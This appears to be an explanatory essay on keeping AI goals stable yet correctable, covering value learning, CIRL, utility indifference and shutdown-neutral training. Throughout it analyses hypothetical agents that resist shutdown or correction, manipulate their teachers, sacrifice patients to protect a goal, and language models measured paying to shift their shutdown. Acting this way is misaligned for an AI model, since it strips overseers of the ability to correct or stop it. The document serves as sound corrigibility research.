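| Qwen-2 | 75–100 → 0.7–21 | 69.9 → 70.0 | 14.5 → 13.3 |

The models also kept refusing for longer as the researchers switched off more heads, which is the best evidence that refusal had become more spread out. The improvement against jailbreaks is harder to interpret because the figures compare the retrained models with the originals, so some of the improvement may come from the extra safety training rather than from spreading refusal across the heads. Ability fell only slightly, by about one percentage point on the knowledge test for three of the four models.

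### Pulling a drifting goal back

Most of the protection from storing several copies of a goal comes from repairing them regularly. Suppose each of three copies has a 1 per cent chance of failing every month. After five years without repair, a given copy has a 55 per cent chance of being intact, and a majority vote has only a 57 per cent chance of being right. If the agent compares the copies every month and overwrites any that disagrees with the other two, the vote's chance of being right rises to 98 per cent.

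Repair is harder to define when the goal is spread through a mind that also rewrites itself. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes giving the system a metagoal, which is a goal about how it manages its other goals. He doubts that designers can freeze part of a capable system, because the rest would find ways round the frozen part, or the system would persuade or bribe somebody to change it. He wants the system to work at keeping its goals stable while it pursues them. The basic metagoal is

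d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t − N)), with c < 1.

G(t) stands for the system's goals at time t, N is a fixed interval, and d measures how different two sets of goals are. Each change can be at most c times the size of the last. If the first change is 0.1 and c is 0.8, the second can be at most 0.08 and the third at most 0.064, and all the changes together can't exceed 0.5.

The goals therefore settle down, but they may settle up to 0.5 away from where they began, because the rule compares them only with their own recent past. In a later account of the framework, Goertzel describes the metagoal as shrinking the distance to the intended goals. This is a stronger requirement. If d is now the distance to the intended goal, it says that

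d_next ≤ k · d, with k < 1.

With k = 0.8, a goal that starts 1 unit away is at most 0.8 away after one step and 0.11 away after ten.

Goertzel bases his argument on the contraction mapping theorem. If a process brings any two starting points closer by at least a fixed ratio each time it runs, then repeating it leads to the same final point from every start. For example, repeatedly halving a number and adding 1 brings any number close to 2. If self-modification acted on goals this way, a system whose goal was paperclips and one whose goal was stamps would end up with the same goal, so the process protects the intended goal only if that is the one it leads to.

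It also isn't clear that the 2024 metagoal produces a contraction. The paperclip system and the stamp system could both make smaller and smaller changes, as the metagoal requires, without ever getting closer to each other. Goertzel argues that the system will contract on average, but he calls his proofs semi-formal, and this step seems to need an extra assumption.

He doesn't expect the changes to stop altogether. Random events keep pushing the goals around, and he compares the system to a damped spring that keeps trembling because something keeps knocking it. If each disturbance adds at most δ to the distance from the intended goal, then

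d_next ≤ k · d + δ.

The distance stops growing when the pull back equals the push, at d = δ/(1 − k). With k = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, the long-run bound is 0.25. A weaker pull of k = 0.95 raises the bound to 1, and with k = 1 there is no bound. Under the 2024 rule, the same calculation would limit only the size of each change, so a long series of small changes in one direction could still carry the goal any distance.

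Goertzel lists several ways the method could fail. The system might put too little effort into the metagoal, or rare disasters might change its goals more than it can correct. The measure of distance might also leave out something important. A measure that compared only wording, for instance, would miss a change in what "recovered" means. He considers letting the system improve the measure, provided it judges each new measure by the old one and makes these changes smaller over time as well.

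### Goals that grow back

In *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), Goertzel extends the idea from changes a system chooses to damage it suffers. He asks what would happen if somebody deleted the sentence stating the system's goal. A chatbot whose goal is in its prompt would stop pursuing it. But an honest person's honesty is also in their habits, memories and relationships, so they would probably stay honest even if they forgot the principle.

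Goertzel distinguishes three grades of having a goal. A system stores a goal if it contains a statement of it, and the goal is stable if the system's deliberate changes don't drift away from it. The system possesses the goal if it would regrow it after losing the statement, and the regrown goal would control its behaviour. If someone deleted the medical agent's definition of "recovered", the agent might work it out again from past decisions and doctors' comments, then reconnect it to its planning.

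To make this precise, Goertzel imagines a dial that shows how far the system is from securely having its goal. At zero, the goal is intact and in control. The system possesses the goal if it meets two conditions:

- **Repair:** the system's ordinary thinking, remembering and tidying up tend to turn the dial back down.
- **Limited damage:** damage turns the dial up only in proportion to its size. If losing 1 per cent of the relevant memories adds at most 0.02, losing 10 per cent adds at most 0.2.

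A system needs both repair and vetting of deliberate changes to keep its goal. Even with perfect vetting, a system that can't repair itself slowly loses its goal through forgetting, data corruption and covert tampering, because these changes bypass vetting. Excellent repair is not enough either, since a single large unvetted change can leave too little to rebuild the goal from.

When changes, damage and repair happen together, the system has to compare how much changes and damage raise the dial with how much repair lowers it. If each round of change and damage raises the dial by 0.05 and repair then lowers it by 0.04, no single step looks alarming, but the dial rises by 1 every 100 rounds. Vetting should therefore take the dial's current reading into account. If the system can recover from any reading up to 0.4, a change that adds 0.2 is acceptable when the dial is at 0.1 but not at 0.3.

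If repair is strong enough, a change only has to be small enough for repair to deal with, whereas the earlier metagoal required each change to bring the system closer to its goal. Longer gaps between changes allow larger changes. Suppose repair removes a fifth of the distance each day and the dial must never exceed 0.25. The system can then make a change of 0.05 every day or one of about 0.17 every five days. The second option allows a change more than three times as large, but the total over five days falls from 0.25 to about 0.17, so a system that makes larger, less frequent changes has to change more slowly overall.

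Goertzel plans to build this into Hyperon, his team's software for general AI, and into OmegaClaw, agents that combine language models with a long-term store of linked knowledge. Each value would have its own region of that store, along with the memories that support it and rules for repairing it. The designers would check that the rules restore the same value whatever order they run in, since otherwise the same damage could lead to different goals. They would also have to reserve some computing time for repair, or an attacker could destroy a goal indirectly by keeping the system too busy to repair it.

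The post summarises a technical paper subtitled *Regenerative Possession, Auditable Continuity, and the Emotional Logic of Self-Modification in Hyperon*, which contains the theorems and proofs. For the experiments, which are still to come, Goertzel proposes copying an agent into a sandbox, deleting the goal's statement, some of its supporting memories or its links to action, and timing the recovery. This would show how much damage a goal can survive, which he calls its "regenerative depth". Researchers could then check whether that number predicts recovery from kinds of damage they hadn't tried. He believes that OmegaClaw agents can already possess goals, but gives no measurements. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (August 2026), he reported that his team was still designing a set of tests for the agents' general abilities.

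Nobody yet knows whether a deleted goal would come back in these systems, or whether it would be the same goal if it did. If the agent had acted on a corrupted goal for a month before anyone noticed, its memories would partly support the corrupted version. Goertzel points out that kittens can regain their sight after losing much of their visual cortex. This is encouraging evidence that abilities can recover, but a value might return in a slightly different form without the system detecting the change.

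The condition of limited damage is also doubtful for ordinary language models. When Huang and colleagues switched off 5 per cent of Llama-3's attention heads, it gave instructions it had previously refused to give, so its refusals seem to fail abruptly. Their retraining made the failure more gradual, so designers may be able to create this property even where it doesn't arise by itself.

*Dalek* (2026) reports a related experiment with self-repairing software, although it doesn't concern goals. The software rebuilt a communication channel after losing the channel's records, and when one machine in a group went down, a neighbour restarted it. But the software repairs itself by comparing its current state with a stored specification, which is the part that corresponds to a goal. These tests don't show that a system could rebuild the specification itself.

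### The cost of extra copies

Five separate reward models need roughly five times the computation of one. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, including one in which several scorers share most of a network and differ only in the last step. This design probably gives less protection than separate models, because any error in the shared part will affect every scorer.

Improvements take longer too, since the agent has to make each one in every copy. Goertzel compares this to changing the structure of a database, where programmers supply a map from the old structure to the new one. Without such a map, the repair rules may no longer reattach a value in the right place.

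Different formulations will also give different answers in new situations, and the agent needs a rule for what to do then. Suppose the medical agent meets its first patient with a lasting disability. Its written definition and its past cases both give this outcome 1, because neither covers disability. Only the questionnaire gives the right value, 0.2, which is what the designers would give. By majority vote the outcome counts as 1, so the agent chooses the short treatment, as it did with a single definition.

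If the agent used the average score, 0.73, or the lowest, 0.2, it would choose the long treatment. But using the lowest score works poorly when one formulation is corrupted. If that formulation gave every outcome 0, the agent would be indifferent between curing a patient and letting them die. The agent could ask a doctor whenever its formulations disagree, though they might disagree most often in unusual emergencies, when there is little time to ask.

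Redundancy also protects a goal that is wrong. If the designers correct one of three copies, the other two will outvote it, and the next round of repair will erase the correction. The designers have to find and change every copy at once, which is difficult if the goal can also regrow from memories and habits. A reader of Goertzel's post objects that the dial measures only movement away from the established goal, so it can't distinguish damage from a justified correction. The vetting Goertzel describes doesn't help, because it tests whether the system can absorb a change, not whether the change is right. Another reader adds that repairing one value may damage others when resources are limited.

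Goertzel doesn't want goals to stay fixed forever. At 18 he expected never to have children, because they would distract him from research, but he now has five. If his mind had been very good at restoring its earlier goals, he might not have had any. Language models could have the same problem. Spreading refusal over many heads makes it harder for an attacker to remove, but may also make it harder for developers to change when a model refuses too much. Llama-2, for example, refuses four in five innocent requests that look suspicious.

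## Learning the goal under a fixed rule

The medical agent's goal was wrong about disability from the start, and storing it in more places only made the mistake harder to correct. Designers who expect to make mistakes like this can give an agent a fixed rule for working out its goal instead of the goal itself. The agent uses the rule to update its estimate of the goal as evidence comes in. Researchers call this value learning.

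### An agent that is unsure of its goal

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) describes an agent that considers many utility functions, any of which might be the right one. For every history h of actions and observations, its rule gives each utility function U a probability, P(U | h). The agent then takes the action a with the highest value of

Σ_h P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h),

where P(h | a) is the chance that taking a leads to the history h. In other words, the agent imagines each possible future, works out how likely each utility function would be given everything that happened in it, and scores that future with the weighted average.

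*value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a drone that delivers a sandwich. The right utility function rewards delivery to the office if the customer is at work, and to the house if the customer is at home. When the drone learns where the customer is, it also learns which function applies.

Designers could instead let new training data overwrite the agent's utility function. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains why this may fail. Suppose a system gives high scores to futures full of mechanical figures that imitate happy people. It predicts that more training data would lower those scores and lead it to build fewer figures. Its current utility function rates that outcome as worse, so the system will remove the part of itself that learns from the data if it can.

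The medical agent example shows the difference in numbers. The long treatment leads to full recovery and is worth 0.97. The short treatment leaves a disability and is worth 0.99 if disability counts as a full success, but 0.19 if it doesn't. Before treating anyone, the agent can ask the doctors whether it does. The table compares three designs for this agent. The overwriting agent currently counts disability as a full success and expects the doctors to change that. The other two consider both answers equally likely.

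| Agent | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting: scores the future with its present utility function | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Uncertain, but scores the future with today's probabilities | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Dewey's value learner: scores each future with the probabilities it would have then | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The overwriting agent avoids the doctors because their answer would make it choose the long treatment, which it now considers slightly worse. Dewey's agent asks them because it gains 0.02 by switching to the short treatment if they say that disability counts as a full success, and loses nothing otherwise.

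The agent in the middle row is uncertain about its goal and still refuses to learn. By today's probabilities the short treatment is worth only 0.59, so the agent counts the half of its futures in which it chooses that treatment as mistakes, even though it would choose the treatment only after learning that it was the right one. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this the naive version of the "Cake or Death" problem, after an agent that is unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people. The problem arises when the formula uses the probability of each utility function given the present evidence instead of its probability in each future. Armstrong warns that designers can easily make this small change without noticing.

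Dewey's agent differs from the hedonistic agent, although both score the future by what they will value later. The inner sum in Dewey's formula assigns one number to each history, so it is itself a utility function, and it never changes. A value learner therefore has a reason to preserve this function, including its learning rule, just as the realistic agent has a reason to preserve its own utility function. The value learner also gains nothing by editing its stored goal to return 1 every time, provided that its rule doesn't count such an edit as evidence about the right goal.

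Researchers are still working out the mathematics of agents that score whole histories. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from maximising a reward signal to maximising a wider class of utility functions over histories. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop predicting partway through a history, which some researchers interpret as a chance that the agent dies. Designers have to decide how much utility to assign to these unfinished histories.

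### Steering the lesson

The evidence in a history depends partly on what the agent does, so an agent that can't change its learning rule may still be able to choose what it learns. Armstrong suggests that it could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, ask leading questions, or bribe someone to give the answer it wanted. Soares adds that an agent might change its operators' preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Designers can't simply forbid the agent to affect its operators, because any question affects the person who answers it.

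*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. The child adopts a goal that yields a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker", but only 1 if it is "doctor". Whether the child can influence which goal it adopts depends on what the parents would say.

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's policy affects the goal it can expect to end up with, averaged over what might happen. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing which parent to ask, and will ask the mother.

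A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment settle which goal is right and the agent only discovers those facts. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for each reward function R in each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The history h affects the goal only by showing which environment the agent is in. If the parents always agree but the child doesn't yet know their answer, the child's learning is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact.

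Dewey's formula permits both kinds of learning because it does not restrict where the probabilities P(U | h) come from. For example, it allows a rule under which the right goal is whatever the mother or father says first.

Riggable learning can lead an agent to do something that is worse by every goal it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother now costs 1, whichever career the child ends up in:

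| Choice | Result by the banker goal | Result by the doctor goal | Goal the child adopts | Reward the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by both goals, but the child asks the mother, because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the agent's best policy certain to do worse, by all of them, than another policy it could have followed. Some riggable learners avoid this loss, but only because their rewards happen to have favourable values. If the process isn't riggable, the loss never occurs.

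An agent can sometimes manipulate a learning process even when it isn't riggable. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player that will learn from a coin toss which colour it plays and will be rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for the other colour's victory instead. Each goal still has a one-half chance, so the process isn't riggable. But the player will make the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

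They also tested the career example with a simulated robot on a small grid, where it could collect money or a stethoscope and lost 0.1 with each step. In one test, both parents were certain to say "doctor". The robot could predict this, but its rule counted only answers it had heard. If it asked neither parent, the rule treated the two goals as equally likely, so the robot went straight for the money and scored 4.9 under that rule. Under the doctor goal, it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9.

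Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. An agent told to maximise whatever somebody will write on paper in an hour can do the writing itself. If its goal is instead what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, its own writing gives it no information about that goal. In the grid test, the corrected robot pursued whatever the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her, and it took the stethoscope. They acknowledge that designers would still have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent", which brings back the problem of keeping a meaning fixed while the agent's ontology changes.

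### Learning the goal from a person

Another way to put the goal beyond the agent's control is to define it as what some person already wants. The person's statements are then only evidence about those preferences, so an agent that tricks the person into giving a convenient answer learns nothing about them. A commenter in the discussion *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* makes this point in defence of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the best-known design of this kind.

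*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a human and a robot. The human's reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows, although both players know how likely each value was at the start. Both act, see each other's actions, and receive the human's reward. The robot's objective of serving the human stays fixed while its estimate of θ changes. For example, it may learn that the human wants coffee in the morning without coming to want coffee itself.

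In the main example, θ measures how much the human prefers paperclips to staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot expects the human to make two staples if θ is below a third. If it sees two staples, its average estimate of θ is one sixth. It then values 90 staples at 75 and the mixture at 50, so it makes 90 staples.

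The human has a reason to teach because the human also gains when the robot learns. With θ = 0.49, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. In the best solution to the game, the human makes one of each, worth 1.00, to show that the preference is nearly balanced. The robot then makes the mixture, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, so the human gains 4.1 after giving up 0.02.

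The robot has a similar reason to accept correction. If the human objects to what it is doing, even by reaching for the off switch, the objection is evidence about θ. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), the central lesson of the approach is that uncertainty can make it rational for a robot to leave its off switch alone.

### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky objects that this incentive lasts only as long as the robot has something to learn. Suppose the doctors try to switch off the medical agent, and it takes this as evidence that its best guess about the goal was wrong. Two equally likely goals remain, and they call for opposite treatments. If the agent picks one, its expected score is 0.5. It does better by letting the doctors take over, for an expected score of 0.8, because they will pursue the right goal, though less efficiently than the agent could.

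But the agent could also keep itself running, study the doctors until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal for a score of 0.95. Once it has learned all it can, it has "fully updated" and learns nothing new from the doctors' objections. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off now.

Its resistance may do no harm if one of the candidate goals is right. But suppose the doctors objected because the treatment is painful, and pain is not a factor in any of the candidates. The agent could then learn everything its rule allows and still settle on a goal that the doctors reject. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay explaining the objection, gives a more extreme example in which an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Once it learns from people that the colour is red, it kills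 them and makes red paperclips.

Designers can't easily avoid this problem by making the agent believe it will never learn the goal. The agent defers because it thinks people's choices reflect the right goal, and if they do, it can learn the goal by watching them. If some uncertainty can't be resolved, the agent will eventually act on the average of the goals that remain possible, and that average is as fixed as any other goal.

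Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of CIRL, replied in the same essay that a method for learning human values is progress, just as a correct algorithm for square roots is progress for someone who needs the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that such a method is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but answers that if the method leads the agent to the wrong goal, the agent is no easier to shut down than if it had been given that goal directly.

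Russell also maintains that the AI would let itself be switched off, and asks critics to consider an agent that starts from a weak prior, one that commits it to very little, and converges gradually. This would be a good answer if the prior were broad enough to include the doctors' concern about pain, because the agent would then learn the right goal by studying the doctors. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether anyone can write such a prior, and nobody has yet done so for human values in general.

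Some defenders of value learning think the objection asks for something impossible, because an agent that reasons well will eventually notice when people are confused about what they want and can't keep treating their every objection as decisive. A commenter in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepts that uncertainty matters only while there is something left to learn, but doesn't find the objection very compelling and doubts the approach for other reasons. A practical alternative is to let a weaker system learn the goal first and have people inspect the result before a powerful agent acts on it. The powerful agent would then have less opportunity to influence what it learns, but it would have to stop learning about its goal or face the same problems again.

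Recent papers suggest that deference can fail well before an agent has fully updated. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), deference requires the agent's uncertainty to be well calibrated and the human to be rational enough for an intervention to be informative. Those who first made the argument had also recognised that an agent might disable its off switch, learn the same information from another source, and only then decide what to do. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that private information can lead even an agent with the right goal to resist shutdown. If the medical agent has seen a test result that the doctors haven't, it may conclude that they are objecting only because they don't know about it.

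### What the learner gives up

Value learning requires a lot from human teachers. In a navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot learned a person's goal better from demonstrations designed to teach than from an expert's. The expert went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teacher would have to spend time showing it the other places too.

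The robot also needs a great deal of computation, because it has to plan over what it might come to believe as well as what might happen. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this computation by an exponential factor, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that exact planning is still too slow for a robot to do as it works. That paper solves the game exactly for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. Approximate methods can handle larger problems. *The Oversight Game* describes AssistanceZero, a 2025 system that helped people build in the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10^400 possible goals.

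While a value learner is uncertain, it will often choose a cautious option that turns out to be unnecessary. If the medical agent can't ask anyone, it will use the long treatment until it is 97.5 per cent sure that disability counts as a full success. If disability does count that way, the agent loses 0.02 on every patient it treats before it is that sure. It is reasonable to accept this loss to avoid risking one of 0.78, but an agent that is uncertain about many things at once will take many such small losses.

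The most serious drawback is that the learning rule may be wrong. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) observes that CIRL replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows that a small error can do serious harm. A robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In a tenth of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot computes the risky option's value as 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so the robot takes the risk whatever the human advises. The error and the bad case occur together 5 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, while even the best outcome is worth only 2.

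A rule can also rest on a false assumption about people. The comment thread *New year, new research agenda post* discusses a rule that assumes nobody can be manipulated. An agent that follows it will deceive people and take their satisfaction as proof that they like being deceived. *The Specification Trap* (2025) questions a more basic assumption, that there is a single utility function for the agent to find. An agent may be certain of this even while it is uncertain which function is right, but there may be no such function if some human values can't be measured against one another, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin believed.

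A value learner can't discover such mistakes by following its rule, and it has a reason to stop its designers from replacing the rule. The designers could build it to let them change the rule while it runs, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify like this will almost certainly be riggable. The agent could influence which goal it learns by influencing those people.

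## Keeping the goal open to correction

The better an agent protects its goal, the harder a mistaken goal is to correct, and the agent may do great harm to keep it. Suppose the medical agent, which still counts a lasting disability as a full success, expects to treat 1,000 patients. If it lets the doctors correct its goal, it will use the long treatment, which its current goal scores at 0.97 per patient, or 970 in total. If it could prevent the correction by letting 20 patients die, it would use the short treatment on the other 980, which its current goal scores at 0.99 per patient, or 970.2 in total. An agent that scores the future by its current goal, like the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, would therefore let the 20 patients die.

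Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study the simplest kind of correction, a button that turns the agent off. They look for a utility function that gives the agent five properties:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or try to get someone else to.
4. It builds only successors that also obey the button.
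5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds that the agent should want to keep the switch working even when it can modify itself.

Soares and colleagues want an agent with no motive to look for ways to avoid correction. They reject merely penalising it for deceiving people or blocking the button, because an agent that still wanted to avoid correction would search for a way that the penalties didn't cover. An agent that is unsure of its goal, as in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), might stop deferring once it has nothing left to learn. The methods below are meant to work even on an agent that is certain of its goal.

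### Paying the agent not to care

The designers start with two utility functions. The normal function describes the agent's task and may contain mistakes. The shutdown function rewards turning off safely. The obvious plan is to use the normal function and switch to the shutdown function if somebody presses the button.

Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from working and 2 from shutting down, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the doctors will press the button. Its expected utility is 6. Disconnecting the button would raise this to 10, so the agent would give up almost 4 units of utility to do that. If the designers raise the reward for shutting down to 15, the agent gets more utility when the doctors press the button. Soares and colleagues warn that it might then do harm on purpose to make them press it.

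Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, nevertheless defend making shutdown the agent's goal. An agent that worked out how to escape human control would turn itself off, which would at least warn people about its abilities. Goldstein and Robinson think manipulation is a less serious risk than Soares and colleagues suggest. But the agent would still have a motive to manipulate people, and the designers would have to make useful work the easiest way for it to get shut down.

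Setting both rewards to 10 removes both motives, but only until the agent's prospects change. If it then wins the lottery, it has a new reason to stay on. Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, keeps the two sides equal by adding a correction term. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, an agent that takes action a receives

- U_N if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

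U_N and U_S are the normal and shutdown utilities, and E is the average the agent expects. If the agent expects 10 from U_N and 2 from U_S, the correction term is 8, so it expects a total of 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. If someone presses the button, the agent will shut down, because the correction term is fixed by then and the agent can gain only by following U_S.

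The designers have to be careful about when they calculate the compensation. Carey describes a naive version that gives the agent whatever it could still have expected when it reached the button. This doesn't stop the agent from avoiding the button earlier if doing so brings a slight benefit. For example, it might take the button apart to use its components for something else.

### What an indifferent agent ignores

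Soares and colleagues prove that an indifferent agent acts exactly as if it believed nobody would press the button, until somebody does. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, describes the same effect. The agent therefore ignores information it ought to use. Suppose the doctors are 90 per cent likely to press the button tonight. A one-day treatment is worth 6, and a two-day treatment is worth 10 if finished and nothing if stopped halfway. The agent compares 10 with 6 and starts the two-day treatment, even though that treatment's expected value is only 1.

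Indifference can also give the agent an incentive to get its button pressed. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal utility, given no press, rises to 10. The correction term gives the agent 10 after tails as well. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after tails, so that people would press it.

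The agent also has no reason to build obedient successors. Suppose it is writing software for the machines on a building site, and making them stop when someone presses the button would lower normal utility by 0.1. If they don't stop, they might injure people, and the shutdown utility falls from 2 to −100. The correction term rises from 8 to 110, so the agent still expects 10. With the safe software it expects 9.9, so it chooses the dangerous software. This happens because the minus sign in f(a) raises the correction term by as much as the shutdown utility falls. LessWrong's page on *Utility indifference* recommends suspicion of any formula that puts a minus sign in front of a utility function.

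This failure is hard to repair because two of the five properties conflict. An agent that acts exactly like a normal maximiser until the button is pressed won't use any resources to keep its successors obedient. Designers could tell it to preserve the button above all else, but then it might use up all its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Somebody has to decide how much normal utility the agent should give up for obedience. Armstrong's version of indifference avoids the problem with successors, but according to Soares and colleagues it makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

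### A layer that the agent protects

Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* puts the balancing calculation into a safety layer around the agent's goal. Authorised people can replace the goal inside the layer while the agent runs, and the layer adjusts the agent's score so that the agent expects neither to gain nor to lose from the replacement. Holtman proves that this works for arbitrarily capable agents in a universe that isn't hostile. These agents also have an incentive to protect the main parts of the layer, so they preserve people's ability to change the goal instead of preserving the goal itself. This is closer to what Soares and colleagues wanted than plain indifference is.

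In a hostile universe, other forces may be strong enough to break the layer, which could leave an ordinary maximiser with the usual reasons to resist correction. Even if the layer stays intact, the agent has no reason to prepare for a new goal, because it expects neither gain nor loss from it. For example, if the doctors plan to introduce a new treatment next month, the agent won't order the drugs now.

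In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) makes the more basic criticism that methods like Holtman's restrict how the agent may describe the world. These methods have problems if the description includes the agent itself and the signals that change its goal, both of which a capable agent would presumably notice.

### No preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved three theorems that help explain why the shutdown problem is hard. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) illustrates one of them with an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, protect it or try to press it. Suppose the chance that the button is pressed is 50 per cent if the agent leaves it alone, 10 per cent if the agent protects it and 90 per cent if the agent tries to press it. If the agent assigns a value of 10 to staying on and 2 to shutting down, the expected values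 of these options are 6, 9.2 and 2.8, so it protects the button.

The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences aren't circular and don't depend on which other options are available, that it prefers better chances of better results, and that it plans by predicting its own later choices. It also assumes that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about having tampered with it. The agent doesn't need a utility function. If such an agent prefers what it expects without a press, it will reliably prevent one, and if it prefers what it expects after a press, it will cause one. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Thornley's theorems together show that patience about the future and the ability to discriminate between options make an agent useful but can also strengthen its motive to manipulate the button.

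Utility indifference avoids the theorem with an exact tie, but a slight improvement to either side breaks it. Thornley instead proposes an agent with no preference between the two sides, even when one improves slightly. Similarly, someone who can't decide between medicine and music will probably remain undecided if the hospital offers another £10 a month. Preferences with gaps like this are called incomplete. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, point out that Thornley's theorems and several related ones all assume complete preferences.

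Thornley wants the gaps in an agent's preferences to fall between histories of different lengths, where a history ends when the agent shuts down. Suppose an agent can shut down after 50,000 steps with a report that scores 5 or 3, or after 100,000 steps with one that scores 9 or 7. It prefers 5 to 3 and 9 to 7. But it has no preference between a 5 after 50,000 steps and a 9 after 100,000, so it chooses between them at random.

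Real agents can seldom choose exactly when they will shut down, but they can often change the odds. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent with these preferences will be neutral, which means that it never gives anything up to shift probability between shutdown times. Suppose an agent is summarising a legal case, with a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown and a 35 per cent chance of a late one. Its summary would score 3 if the shutdown came early and 9 if it came late, for an average of 5.1. If the agent spent time on a script to manage its own running, it could change the odds to 25 and 75 per cent, but the scores would fall to 1 and 7, for an average of 5.5. An ordinary maximiser writes the script. A neutral agent declines, giving up 0.4 points on average, because the script makes the summary worse whether the shutdown comes early or late.

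### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward to teach this. The agent plays the same small game many times, collecting coins on a grid where it can press a button to delay its shutdown. In run i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here a is the number of earlier runs of the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of this length, and λ is a constant below 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in its first three runs. A fourth run that collects the maximum earns 0.85 if it is long and 1.17 if it is short. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths and has to choose at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy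 under this reward picks each length equally often and collects as much as that length allows.

The first experiments used a simple algorithm on a single grid. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks with two standard algorithms and tested them on grids the networks hadn't seen. These networks scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while networks trained on an ordinary reward scored 0. A perfect score is 1 when there are two run lengths. Usefulness, the share of available coins an agent collects given the length of its run, was 0.74 with both algorithms, against 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary networks. The researchers hadn't expected an improvement and suspect that choosing at random kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

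They also trained language models on 2,048 prompts about tasks such as analysing a dataset. Their early results depended partly on the order of the options in the prompts, so they repeated the experiments with larger models and shuffled options. The table gives the results from the October 2026 update of *Towards shutdownable agents*. The figure before each arrow is for ordinary training, and the figure after it is for the new reward. The last two columns show how often a model paid to change its shutdown time in tests like the legal summary.

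| Model | Usefulness | Paid to influence shutdown (%) | Paid when the gain was small (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.000 → 0.995 | 87.0 → 67.7 | 70.9 → 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.000 → 0.998 | 98.4 → 93.4 | 90.7 → 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.999 → 0.990 | 86.1 → 66.2 | 75.7 → 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.999 → 0.993 | 94.4 → 75.4 | 92.9 → 71.2 |

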